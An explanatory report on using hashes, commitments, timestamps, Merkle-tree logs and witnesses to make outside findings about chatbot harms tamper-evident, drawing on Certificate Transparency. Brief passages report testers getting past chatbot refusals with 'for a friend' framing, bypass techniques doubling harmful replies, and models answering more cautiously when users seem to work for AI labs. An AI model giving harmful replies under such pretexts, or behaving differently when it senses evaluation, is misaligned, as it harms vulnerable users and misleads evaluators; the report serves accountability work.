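# Tamper-evident records for outside findings about AI harms

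## Outside findings about AI harms and what a record can prove

An outside finding is a claim about harm from an AI system, published by someone other than the system's developer, the company that builds and serves it. Charities, academics, journalists, government watchdogs and people suing AI companies all publish such claims, and developers often dispute them. The disputes are usually about conversations that no third person saw, with a product that may have changed since. Other fields have tools for similar problems. Web browsers rely on public logs that expose an operator who alters an entry, medical researchers register their plans before they collect data, and drug manufacturers keep records of who changed what and when. Whether such tools can make outside findings trustworthy and open to challenge depends on what a record can prove.

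A record is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a trace that others can detect. Similarly, the seal on a medicine bottle shows the buyer whether someone has opened it, though it doesn't prevent opening. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a piece of evidence. For a chatbot transcript, it would cover the account, the settings, the product version, the date, and everyone who has held the file since. A finding is contestable if critics can see enough of the evidence to dispute particular points and can publish their answer where readers of the finding will see it. A record can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a nonprofit seals its transcripts and shows them to nobody, its record is tamper-evident, but critics cannot contest its finding in any detail.

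### Who makes outside findings and what they hold

An evaluator is the outside person or body that tests a system or investigates a harm. Many evaluators are nonprofits whose staff pose as ordinary users. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers set up accounts for three simulated teenagers. Each account sent ChatGPT 20 prompts on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. The team then repeated each test 20 times through the API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model directly, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. According to CommBox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the same research, the team had screen recordings, a list of prompts written beforehand and the API replies, 638 of which it counted as harmful. The recordings show the app, but the 53% figure comes from the API, so anyone who uses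 it to describe what teenagers see has to assume that the app and the API behave alike.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested multi-step attacks on both developer systems and consumer products. The share of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product. Differences between the companies' models explain part of that range, but it is wide enough that a finding means little unless it names the exact product tested.

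A missing alert is harder to document than a chatbot's reply. Testers for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. They also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no parental alerts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). A screenshot can document an alert that arrived, but to document that none came, the testers have to show that the accounts were properly linked and that somebody watched the inbox for long enough.

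Journalists run tests too, sometimes with campaigners. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys and found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Reporters may also hold leaked documents and interviews with sources they have promised not to name. Academics more often have code, a dataset and a written scoring guide. Government watchdogs also produce findings. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four AI platforms.

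Users who sue start with their own chat histories and, unlike campaign groups, can ask a court to order the developer to hand over internal records. Lawsuits can also use findings from other sources. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relayed the center's statement that its earlier ChatGPT research was helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. A nonprofit may then have to defend, under cross-examination, transcripts it gathered for a public report.

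### How developers answer

The developer holds the server logs, the version history and the settings of every account, and it usually uses that advantage when it responds to a finding. It may argue that the evaluator tested the wrong version or used the wrong settings, that the prompts were unrealistic, that the published examples were the worst of a large batch, or that it has already fixed the problem.

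The objection about versions has merit because one product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update cut undesired replies in conversations about mental distress by 65–80%. In the same document, the October version scored better than the August version on sexual and exploitative content (0.910 against 0.785, where higher is better) and slightly worse on extremism (0.925 against 0.933). Two people who tested ChatGPT, one in September and one in mid-October, could both have reported honestly and still disagreed. Even a date may not identify the model that replied. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system may switch a sensitive conversation to another model, one message at a time. He added that ChatGPT will name the active model when a user asks. A tester can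 record that answer but would still be relying on the product to identify its own model correctly.

In reply to Common Sense Media, OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Evaluators can weaken such objections about settings and design by recording the settings they used. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* lists the simulated user's age and city, the use of a VPN to place the account in Ireland, and the only setting the researchers changed from its default.

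Complaints about unrealistic prompts are harder to answer with records, since both sides may agree on every word of the transcript. In the center's test of the three teenagers, researchers got past refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told Education Week (2025) that "we weren't trying to trick ChatGPT" and that full transcripts were in the reports or available from the research team. The transcripts help against a charge of selective quotation, but they don't show how many real teenagers would try the same excuse. Wording can greatly affect the results. Newsroom America reported that in a later test by the center, the share of harmful replies doubled from 41% to 82% when testers used simple bypass techniques. Developers' own figures have the same limitation. OpenAI cautioned that its evaluations concentrated on cases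 its models handled badly, and that the error rates did not represent average traffic.

Unlike the other answers, "already fixed" can be true even when the finding is correct. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that, after the CNN test, Meta said it had taken steps to address the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. Those replies concern the product after the test. To weigh them, a reader needs to know when the test took place, when the fix went live, and whether anyone outside the company has retried the prompts.

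### Why outside evaluators struggle to reply

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how third parties assessed the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. Most evaluators, like ordinary users, could only send inputs and read outputs. Even those with privileged access rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. Providers updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or swapped in weaker models when their servers were overloaded, without telling anyone. In a related problem, which the paper calls configuration drift, the company changes the instructions, filters, memory or routing around an unchanged model, so an old result no longer describes the product.

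Reporting was also thin. Developers' system cards, published alongside new models, often mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. Confidential contracts set the terms of access and publication. Evaluators had a reason to soften criticism because they needed the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, and they drew on their own experience where published sources ran out, so the list of practical obstacles is closer to testimony than to measurement. The list agrees with other accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarized a 2024 workshop where the auditor Deb Raji described a lack of protection against retaliation and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said there were no settled rules on whom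 to tell about a flaw. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that faster releases and rising computing costs were putting more strain on evaluators. That September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit, even as Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies.

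Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit and which kinds of error or deceit it could have missed.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Inputs and outputs of several versions, plus some non-public information | Any intentional concealment |
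| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the system's internal workings, internal documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs and internal decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, with tamper-evident logs across its infrastructure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

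The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Tamper-evident logging across a company's systems appears only at AAL-4, which the paper described in January 2026 as infeasible at the time and possible by late 2027 at the earliest. That timetable applies to a developer's internal logs. The scheme does not cover a nonprofit that tests a chatbot through consumer accounts, because the paper excludes evaluations that use only public information. The nonprofit can still keep a tamper-evident record of its own tests, at little cost and without the developer's permission.

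### An invented example and five questions

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit runs 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot and scores 62 replies as harmful. Three weeks later, the developer reruns the same conversations and reports 4 harmful replies.

Chatbot replies are partly random, as PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* noted, so two honest runs will rarely match exactly. But randomness alone cannot explain this gap. If each conversation yields at most one harmful reply, the rates are 6.2% and 0.4%. If the true rate were the same in both runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points, and the observed difference of 5.8 points is roughly seven times that. The runs must also differ in the product, the settings, the scoring, or somebody's honesty. Five questions help identify which.

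1. Has anyone changed the record? Suppose the nonprofit published a hash of its transcripts on the day of the test. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file changes. Anyone who later receives the transcripts can check that they are the same files.
2. When did the record exist? A timestamp from an independent party can show that the transcripts existed before the developer's rerun. It sets a latest possible date for their creation and no earliest one.
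3. Who or what produced it? A digital signature ties a file to whoever controls a particular secret key. The nonprofit's signature shows that the nonprofit vouches for a transcript. To tie the words to the chatbot, someone needs evidence from the developer's side or from the connection between the two.
4. Is it complete? The nonprofit may have run 3,000 conversations and recorded the worst 1,000. The developer may have rerun the set five times and reported the best result.
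5. Is the finding correct? Somebody still has to decide whether the 62 replies are harmful, whether the prompts resemble real use, and whether the conclusion follows.

Cryptography mainly helps establish whether a record has changed, when it dates from and, in part, where it came from. It can show that nobody removed an entry from a log, but it cannot reveal a conversation that nobody entered. Showing that a record is complete therefore depends on arrangements outside the log, such as a plan, filed before testing, that sets the number of runs. Cryptography also cannot show that a record is correct, because someone who invents a transcript can hash, timestamp and sign it like any other file. People have to judge correctness by reading the evidence and arguing about it.

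Good records can still narrow the disagreement. If they show that the developer changed the chatbot's filters ten days after the nonprofit's test, the figures of 62 and 4 may both be right, each for the version tested. If the product did not change, the two sides can score each other's transcripts, which would show whether the developer used a narrower definition of harm.

### Who might cheat

The safeguards a record needs depend on whom readers have reason to distrust. The evaluator could invent or edit transcripts, leave out harmless replies, loosen the definition of harm after seeing the results, or backdate a test plan. The developer could fix the model's responses only to the tested prompts and present this as a general improvement, or serve suspected testers a safer model than everyone else gets. It could also rerun the test under settings that few customers use, or deny that a genuine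 conversation took place.

A discrepancy can favor the developer without any cheating. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, Krywko reported. A rerun from accounts that identify their users as staff might therefore look safer than the original test. The effects were small on average, so they would probably not turn 62 into 4.

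The operator of the log could delete or alter an entry, insert one with a false date, or show one version of the log to the nonprofit and another to the developer. The publisher of the finding, which may be a newspaper, a journal or the nonprofit's own website, could reword a claim without notice, make a correction hard to find or leave out the developer's reply. One organization may fill several of these roles. If the nonprofit in the invented case also runs the log and publishes the report, it could rewrite its own records, the log and the report together, and the developer could prove the change only with an earlier copy or fingerprint kept by someone other than the nonprofit.

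## Hashes, timestamps and append-only logs

The cryptography of tamper-evident records keeps fingerprints small, gives them dates, and lets a single one stand for millions of entries.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. One widely used function, SHA-256, always outputs 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. Peter Todd, who developed a timestamping service called OpenTimestamps, gives the SHA-256 hash of a file that contains only the line "Hello World!":

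```
03ba204e50d126e4674c005e04d82e84c21366780af1f43bd54a37816b6ab340
```

Anyone who replaces the exclamation mark with a period before hashing the file gets a completely different string.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires a hash function that is easy to compute and for which nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist in SHA-256, because there are more possible files than 256-bit outputs, but finding one by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

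Collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, protects readers from whoever created the file as well as from outsiders. Without it, a dishonest evaluator could prepare two sets of transcripts with the same hash, publish the hash, and later produce whichever set suited it. Both sets would also have to read like plausible transcripts, which Haber and Stornetta noted makes such a pair even harder to find.

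A hash identifies an exact sequence of bytes, so even harmless changes break the match. Saving a screenshot in another format changes its hash, even if the picture looks the same. Evaluators therefore need to hash the original files before anyone crops, converts or annotates them, and keep those originals.

A hash does not identify who made it, but a digital signature can identify the signer. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with the hash of a file to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes this check without the secret key.

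A signature doesn't show when it was made, since the signer can write any date in the file. This becomes a serious problem if the signing key leaks, because a thief can sign new files with last year's date, and a signer who regrets an old statement can claim that a thief signed it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed getting an outside timestamp on the document and its signature together. If the timestamp is earlier than the theft, the signature is still good, because only the rightful holder could have made it at that time.

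### Commitments and salts

An evaluator may want to commit to a text before showing it to anyone, for example because a developer that sees a test plan in advance could train its model on the test. The evaluator can publish the plan's hash now and the plan itself later. The published hash is called a commitment. It should be binding, meaning that its author cannot later produce a different text that matches it, and hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the text from the hash before the text is published.

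A commitment is binding because collisions are hard to find. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026), of Codebat Technologies, applied this idea to audit records for AI systems in areas such as clinical trials. Kao proved that one of these records cannot pass as evidence of two different events unless someone finds a collision.

A plain hash often fails to hide the text it was made from. Suppose the nonprofit in the invented case commits to the sentence "We found harmful replies in 62 of 1,000 conversations." The developer cannot run the hash function backward, but if it guesses the wording, it can write the sentence with every number from 0 to 1,000, hash all 1,001 versions and look for a match. A laptop can do this in well under a second. The same attack works on a yes-or-no answer, a company's name, a date, or a form with a few blanks.

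The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the author joins to the text before hashing:

```
commitment = HASH(salt || text)
```

The two bars mean that one string follows the other. With a random 256-bit salt, the developer would have to guess the salt as well as the number, and there are 2^256 possible salts. To open the commitment, the nonprofit publishes the text and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. Nobody can check the commitment without the salt, so the nonprofit has to store it as carefully as the text. It also needs a fresh salt for each item, because opening one commitment would expose any others with the same salt to guessing.

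Unsalted hashes can reveal secrets even when the text is impossible to guess. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) warns that anyone who sees two timestamps with the same hash could infer that they refer to the same data. If a journalist publishes the unsalted hash of a leaked memo, the developer can hash its own internal documents and find out which memo leaked.

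A hash commitment does not show whether its author made others. Someone could commit to several test plans and later reveal only the most convenient one, so a commitment to a test plan needs safeguards beyond the hash.

### Timestamps

Scientists used to prove the date of an idea with a laboratory notebook. They made dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, left no page blank, and had a notary stamp the book regularly. Tampering would probably leave marks on the paper. Digital files can be changed without leaving such marks, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the data itself.

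A simple timestamping service keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. It could read its clients' documents, would need a lot of storage, and might lose or corrupt a file. If clients send only hashes, the service learns much less and has much less to store. If it then signs each hash together with the time and returns the result, clients can check it immediately and the service needs no archive. However, the service could still help a client by signing a false date.

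Haber and Stornetta offered two ways to prevent this. In the linking scheme, each certificate includes details of the one before it:

```
C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n))
L(n) = (t(n-1), id(n-1), y(n-1), HASH(L(n-1)))
```

Here n is the certificate's place in the sequence, t the time, id the client's number and y the hash of the client's document. L(n) is the link to the previous certificate. After the next request, the service also tells client n who client n+1 was. A skeptic can then ask the neighboring clients for their certificates and follow the links in either direction. The service cannot easily backdate a document to last Tuesday, because other clients already hold Tuesday's certificates and none of them contains the document's hash. It also cannot issue a certificate for next Tuesday, because that certificate would have to include details of requests that nobody has made yet.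 Someone trying to cheat would have to invent a chain of false certificates longer than the skeptic is willing to check.

The other scheme uses the document's hash to pick k random clients who must sign it as witnesses, so the author cannot choose them. If a fraction p of the clients are dishonest, a forger has to try about (1/p)^k hashes to get only dishonest witnesses. With half the clients dishonest, a forger facing 40 witnesses would need about a trillion attempts. If 90% were dishonest, the same protection would take about 263 witnesses.

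RFC 3161, an internet standard by Adams and colleagues, describes a simpler scheme that requires more trust. The requester sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the file, and the standard forbids it from naming the requester in the token, so the token cannot show who made the file or who submitted it. If a thief steals the authority's key, readers can no longer trust any token signed with that key, even the genuine ones. As a precaution, RFC 3161 suggests getting tokens from two authorities.

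Todd's OpenTimestamps relies on Bitcoin, a digital currency, instead of an authority. Bitcoin records its transactions in a public chain of blocks, and many computers hold copies. Each block has an 80-byte header with an approximate time and a hash that depends on every transaction in the block. A user who puts a file's hash in a transaction can later show the steps that lead from the file to the header. To change the file without breaking those steps, the user would have to find a collision or get the network to accept a different block.

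Todd estimates that a Bitcoin block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is enough to show that the nonprofit's transcripts existed before a rerun three weeks later, but not to show which of two files from the same afternoon came first. The service is free to use because one transaction can cover any number of files. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Todd used it to stamp all 750 million of the archive's files. Users get a receipt in about a second, but the full proof takes a few hours. Until they download the full proof, they depend on a public server for the missing part.

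Lawsuits can last for years, and cryptography can weaken in that time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system relied on. The attack cut the estimated strength of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, according to *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026). Aumasson, a cryptographer, did not expect language models to break symmetric cryptography, which is usually taken to include hash functions. But in December, The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reported fears that AI-assisted discoveries could undermine the encryption tools behind digital currencies. Bitcoin's owners use signatures to control their coins, while Bitcoin timestamps rely mainly on hashes, so a break in the signatures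 would not by itself let anyone forge old timestamps.

Evaluators can renew a timestamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together with a newer method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed stamping only the old certificate, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. Once attackers can find collisions in the old hash function, an old certificate might fit more than one document, so the new stamp has to cover the document too.

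### A file can be older than its timestamp

If the nonprofit timestamps its transcripts on March 10, the stamp shows that they existed by then, but the testers may have made them on March 9 or the previous autumn. If the developer changed the chatbot's filters on March 1, the whole dispute may depend on whether the testers made the transcripts before or after that change, which the timestamp cannot establish. Haber and Stornetta explicitly said that a timestamp is evidence only against backdating.

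Bayer and colleagues pointed out that to show a file is no older than a certain date, its author has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. The hash of a recent Bitcoin block would work. If a folder contains a block hash from March 9 and has a timestamp from March 10, somebody assembled it between those dates. But the folder could still contain old transcripts, because a tester can add the block hash long after a chatbot conversation took place. Haber and Stornetta observed that timestamping can establish both the earliest and latest possible dates for a document only if it is part of how the document is created. Their example was a telephone exchange that cannot connect a call until it has information from the previous one.

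### Hash chains

An evaluator that tests for weeks produces a stream of files. Separate timestamps would date them but would not show that the sequence is intact. A hash chain joins them by including each hash in the calculation of the next. In Kao's version, the chain starts from a string of zeros:

```
c(0) = 000...0
c(j) = HASH(c(j-1) || entry j)
```

The last hash depends on all the entries and their order. If someone alters entry 400 in a chain of 1,000, hashes 400 through 1,000 change. Bayer and colleagues recommended this kind of linking for records such as laboratory notebooks, where the exact order matters.

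The chain offers no protection if one party holds all of it. The nonprofit could replace entry 400, recalculate 601 hashes in a fraction of a second and present a new chain that passes every check. A reader with only the new chain could not detect the switch.

The nonprofit can rule this out by depositing the latest hash elsewhere. Suppose it sends hash 500 to a university library on the day it adds entry 500. If it later alters entry 400, hash 500 in the new chain will not match the library's copy. The nonprofit could still rewrite or drop entries 501 to 1,000 until it deposits another hash. An evaluator that deposits a hash every evening can tamper with at most a day's entries without detection.

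The outside copy has to survive and be easy to find. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing it in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the method's security depends partly on certain hash values being reliably available. If the nonprofit lodges its hash only with a friendly consultant, the developer has reason to ask whether the consultant would substitute a different one.

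Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper also described a daily routine for businesses. A company adds the hash of each new document to a list, then timestamps the list at the end of the day. An investigator can later check each document against the list and see whether any are missing. A testing team could do the same with numbered conversations, and would then have to explain any gap in the numbering.

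Long hash chains are slow to check because a reader needs every intervening entry to connect an early one to the last hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million. Their tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

### Merkle trees

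In a Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and it depends on every entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the rules for the public logs of website certificates, also known as RFC 9162, and note that the method could log any kind of data. The rules use one formula for entries, which form the leaves of the tree, and another for the nodes above them:

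```
leaf = HASH(0x00 || entry)
node = HASH(0x01 || left child || right child)
```

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, someone could join the two hashes beneath a node and present the result as a log entry. That false entry would have the same hash as the node, so two different logs could share a root.

A tree with eight entries, d0 to d7, looks like this:

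```
                      root
                  /           \
          h0123                   h4567
         /     \                 /     \
     h01         h23         h45         h67
    /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
  h0    h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7
  |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
  d0    d1    d2    d3    d4    d5    d6    d7
```

Here h5 is the leaf hash of entry d5, h45 is the node above h4 and h5, and so on. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds as many entries as the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch holds the rest. A log of seven entries has four on the left and three on the right.

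The log's operator regularly signs a statement that gives the root, the number of entries and the time. A reader who trusts this root can check whether an entry is in the log without downloading the others. Suppose d5 is one of the nonprofit's transcripts. The operator or the nonprofit supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123. The reader already has the transcript and calculates:

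```
h5    = HASH(0x00 || d5)
h45   = HASH(0x01 || h4 || h5)
h4567 = HASH(0x01 || h45 || h67)
root  = HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

If the result matches the signed root, the transcript is in the log at that position. Changing even a comma in the transcript would change h5 and every hash calculated from it.

An inclusion proof grows slowly with the log, because each extra level of the tree adds one hash to the proof but doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so a proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A proof in a log of a billion entries would need about 30. The nonprofit can store the proof next to the transcript. Readers then don't have to request it from the operator, which would reveal their interest in that entry.

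An inclusion proof concerns a single state of the log. To see whether the operator has rewritten history between two states, a reader needs a consistency proof. Suppose a journalist saved the signed root on Monday, when the log had six entries, and returns on Friday, when it has eight. On Monday the tree had h0123 on the left and h45 on the right. The operator now supplies h45, h67 and h0123, and the journalist calculates both roots:

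```
Monday's root = HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h45)
h4567         = HASH(0x01 || h45 || h67)
Friday's root = HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both logs and the operator has only added entries after them. If the operator had replaced d2 on Wednesday, Friday's tree would have a new h0123. The old h0123 produces Monday's root and the new one produces Friday's, but the operator has to supply a single value that produces both, which is impossible without a hash collision. For a log of a million entries, the consistency proof has at most 21 hashes.

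Most of this appeared in Crosby and Wallach's paper, and Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same apart from its handling of incomplete levels. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the operator might be completely dishonest, so they relied on auditors, at least one of them incorruptible, to keep demanding proofs. If the operator knows that nobody will check a new entry, it can change that entry without being caught, and Crosby and Wallach would not call such a log tamper-evident. They also wanted everyone who adds an entry to pass the resulting signed root to auditors immediately. Otherwise, the nonprofit and the operator could later agree to replace a transcript that had become embarrassing.

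Keeping such a log takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, so it could have logged the nonprofit's 1,000 conversations in less than a second. The log can hold salted hashes instead of the conversations, so sensitive transcripts can remain private.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest operator can create a split view by keeping two logs and showing them to different readers. Suppose entry d5 is a genuine test plan in the log shown to the nonprofit, but a different plan in the log shown to a journalist. The operator signs a separate root for each log, and each reader's inclusion proof matches the root that reader received. The operator can extend both logs for years and give each reader valid consistency proofs.

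Proofs alone do not prevent a log from showing different roots to different readers. Each proof lets a reader check the log against a root they already have, but not compare that root with the one shown to somebody else. Laurie and colleagues acknowledged that a misbehaving log could get around their checks in this way, and concluded that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party. They left remedies out of the standard.

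Readers can catch an operator who shows them different logs by comparing the signed roots they have received, which engineers call gossip. If the nonprofit and the journalist hold different roots for a log of the same size, the operator's two signatures prove to anyone that it signed two versions. If their roots are for different sizes, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof. The operator cannot produce one if the two logs differ in any entry that both roots cover.

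Gossip works only if readers are in contact with each other. A judge who receives both the log and the root from the operator has nothing to compare them with. Readers may also rely on a split view before they discover it. As an alternative, Crosby and Wallach suggested that the operator publish its roots where every auditor would see the same ones. A Bitcoin timestamp on each root would not be enough, because the operator could timestamp both versions and show each reader only one timestamp.

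Witnesses can stop a split view before readers rely on it. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness signs the new root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witness signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. An operator who wants to show different readers different versions of the log needs three signatures on each version, so at least one witness must sign both, and one dishonest witness is enough. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses must cheat. In general, if readers require t signatures from n witnesses, a split view needs at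 least 2t − n dishonest witnesses. But a high threshold also makes the log easier to stall. If four of five witnesses must sign, the log stops whenever two are offline.

The calculation counts dishonest witnesses, so it is reassuring only if the witnesses are unlikely to cheat together. Five charities with the same funder would be a weak choice for a log of findings about AI companies. A university, a newspaper, a consumer group and two rival developers would have less reason to collude. A witness needs only the old root, the new root and a few hashes, so it doesn't have to read the entries. Witnessing therefore takes little work, but a witness's signature is no evidence about what the entries contain.

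### False entries

An invented transcript passes every check, even in a log with honest witnesses. Crosby and Wallach accepted that a malicious user could insert garbage, and promised only that nobody could secretly change or hide an entry afterward. Laurie and colleagues left the search for bad entries to interested parties, such as website owners.

Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in an online chat a year ago. A timestamp on the chat log helps only if the person could not have known at the time which words would matter. Otherwise, they could have written two conflicting logs, stamped both and kept the more useful one.

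Haber and Stornetta had made a similar point about business records. If a company stamps every document on the day it is created, then by the time anyone learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them, a property they called "tamper-unpredictable." Routine stamping gives an evaluator's records some of the same protection. If the nonprofit stamps each conversation within minutes, it cannot wait for the developer's reply and then adjust the transcripts to answer it. But the protection is weaker than for business records, because a group that sets out to show that a chatbot is harmful knows from the start which replies would help its case, while a company usually doesn't know which memos will end up in court.

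A log also keeps false entries that were recorded in good faith. Suppose the nonprofit discovers that a tester made up entry 400. If it deletes the entry, it can no longer produce a consistency proof from any root that covered it. It can instead add a new entry that withdraws entry 400. The old inclusion proof will still be valid, so someone who has only that proof and the transcript won't learn of the withdrawal unless they look at the later entries.

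## Certificate Transparency and what it depended on

Certificate Transparency is a system of public append-only logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The logs take in billions of certificates a year. One large company lost its business over false entries, and in another case false entries stayed in public view for months before anyone acted.

### Certificates and the DigiNotar hack

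When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a public key. Organizations called certificate authorities sign these files after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities, called a root store. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, notes that there are hundreds of top-level authorities and that each is a single point of failure. A bank that chooses its authority carefully can still be harmed if a different one signs a certificate for an impostor.

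In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, including some for Google that helped someone spy on users in Iran. No public list existed of the certificates an authority had signed, so website owners could not object to ones they had never seen. The hack led to Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare provides network services to websites and runs some of the Certificate Transparency logs.

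### One certificate from request to alert

Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate runs a monitor, outlined the process in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) on agwa.name. When an online shop orders a certificate, the authority checks that the shop controls its domain name and prepares a precertificate, which has the same details as the final certificate but is not accepted by browsers. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The authority copies these timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the shop.

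When a customer visits the shop, the browser checks for promises from enough logs on its approved list. Browsers usually require two or three promises, depending on how long the certificate lasts, and accept logs from only seven or eight operators, according to Treitz. If there are too few, the customer sees a warning page instead of the shop.

Meanwhile, monitors download the new entries. If the shop has signed up with one, it receives an email about each new certificate for its name. The people running the log and the monitor don't know whether the shop ordered the certificate, so someone at the shop has to read the email and check.

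Browsers check that a log's operator has promised to add a certificate, but not that the certificate is in the log. Requesting an inclusion proof would take time and reveal to the operator which sites a person visits, so none of the browsers Treitz examined does this. A dishonest operator could therefore sign a promise and leave the certificate out of the log, and no monitor would see it. Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, to find out when the system could identify everyone responsible for a false certificate. The basic design could do so only if the log was honest. Adding gossip did not remove that condition, because comparing signed roots cannot reveal an entry that is missing from every copy. An extension of the design, used in Chrome, removed it by having users who opt in send Google some of the promises their browsers receive, so that Google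 can check whether the certificates are in the logs.

### How browsers punished Symantec

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities when people began finding certificates in the logs that it should not have issued. Treitz cites the case as a success for the system. In 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that Symantec employees had created as a test, and required the company to log every certificate it issued from then on. Outsiders reported more faulty certificates in 2017, and browser makers announced they would phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, and in 2018 Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems. The company could hardly deny issuing the certificates, because they carried its signature.

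Browser makers also have milder penalties. According to agwa.name, an authority that breaks their rules must publish an incident report, answer questions from the public and record the failure in its next audit. It risks expulsion if it handles the incident badly or keeps repeating the failure.

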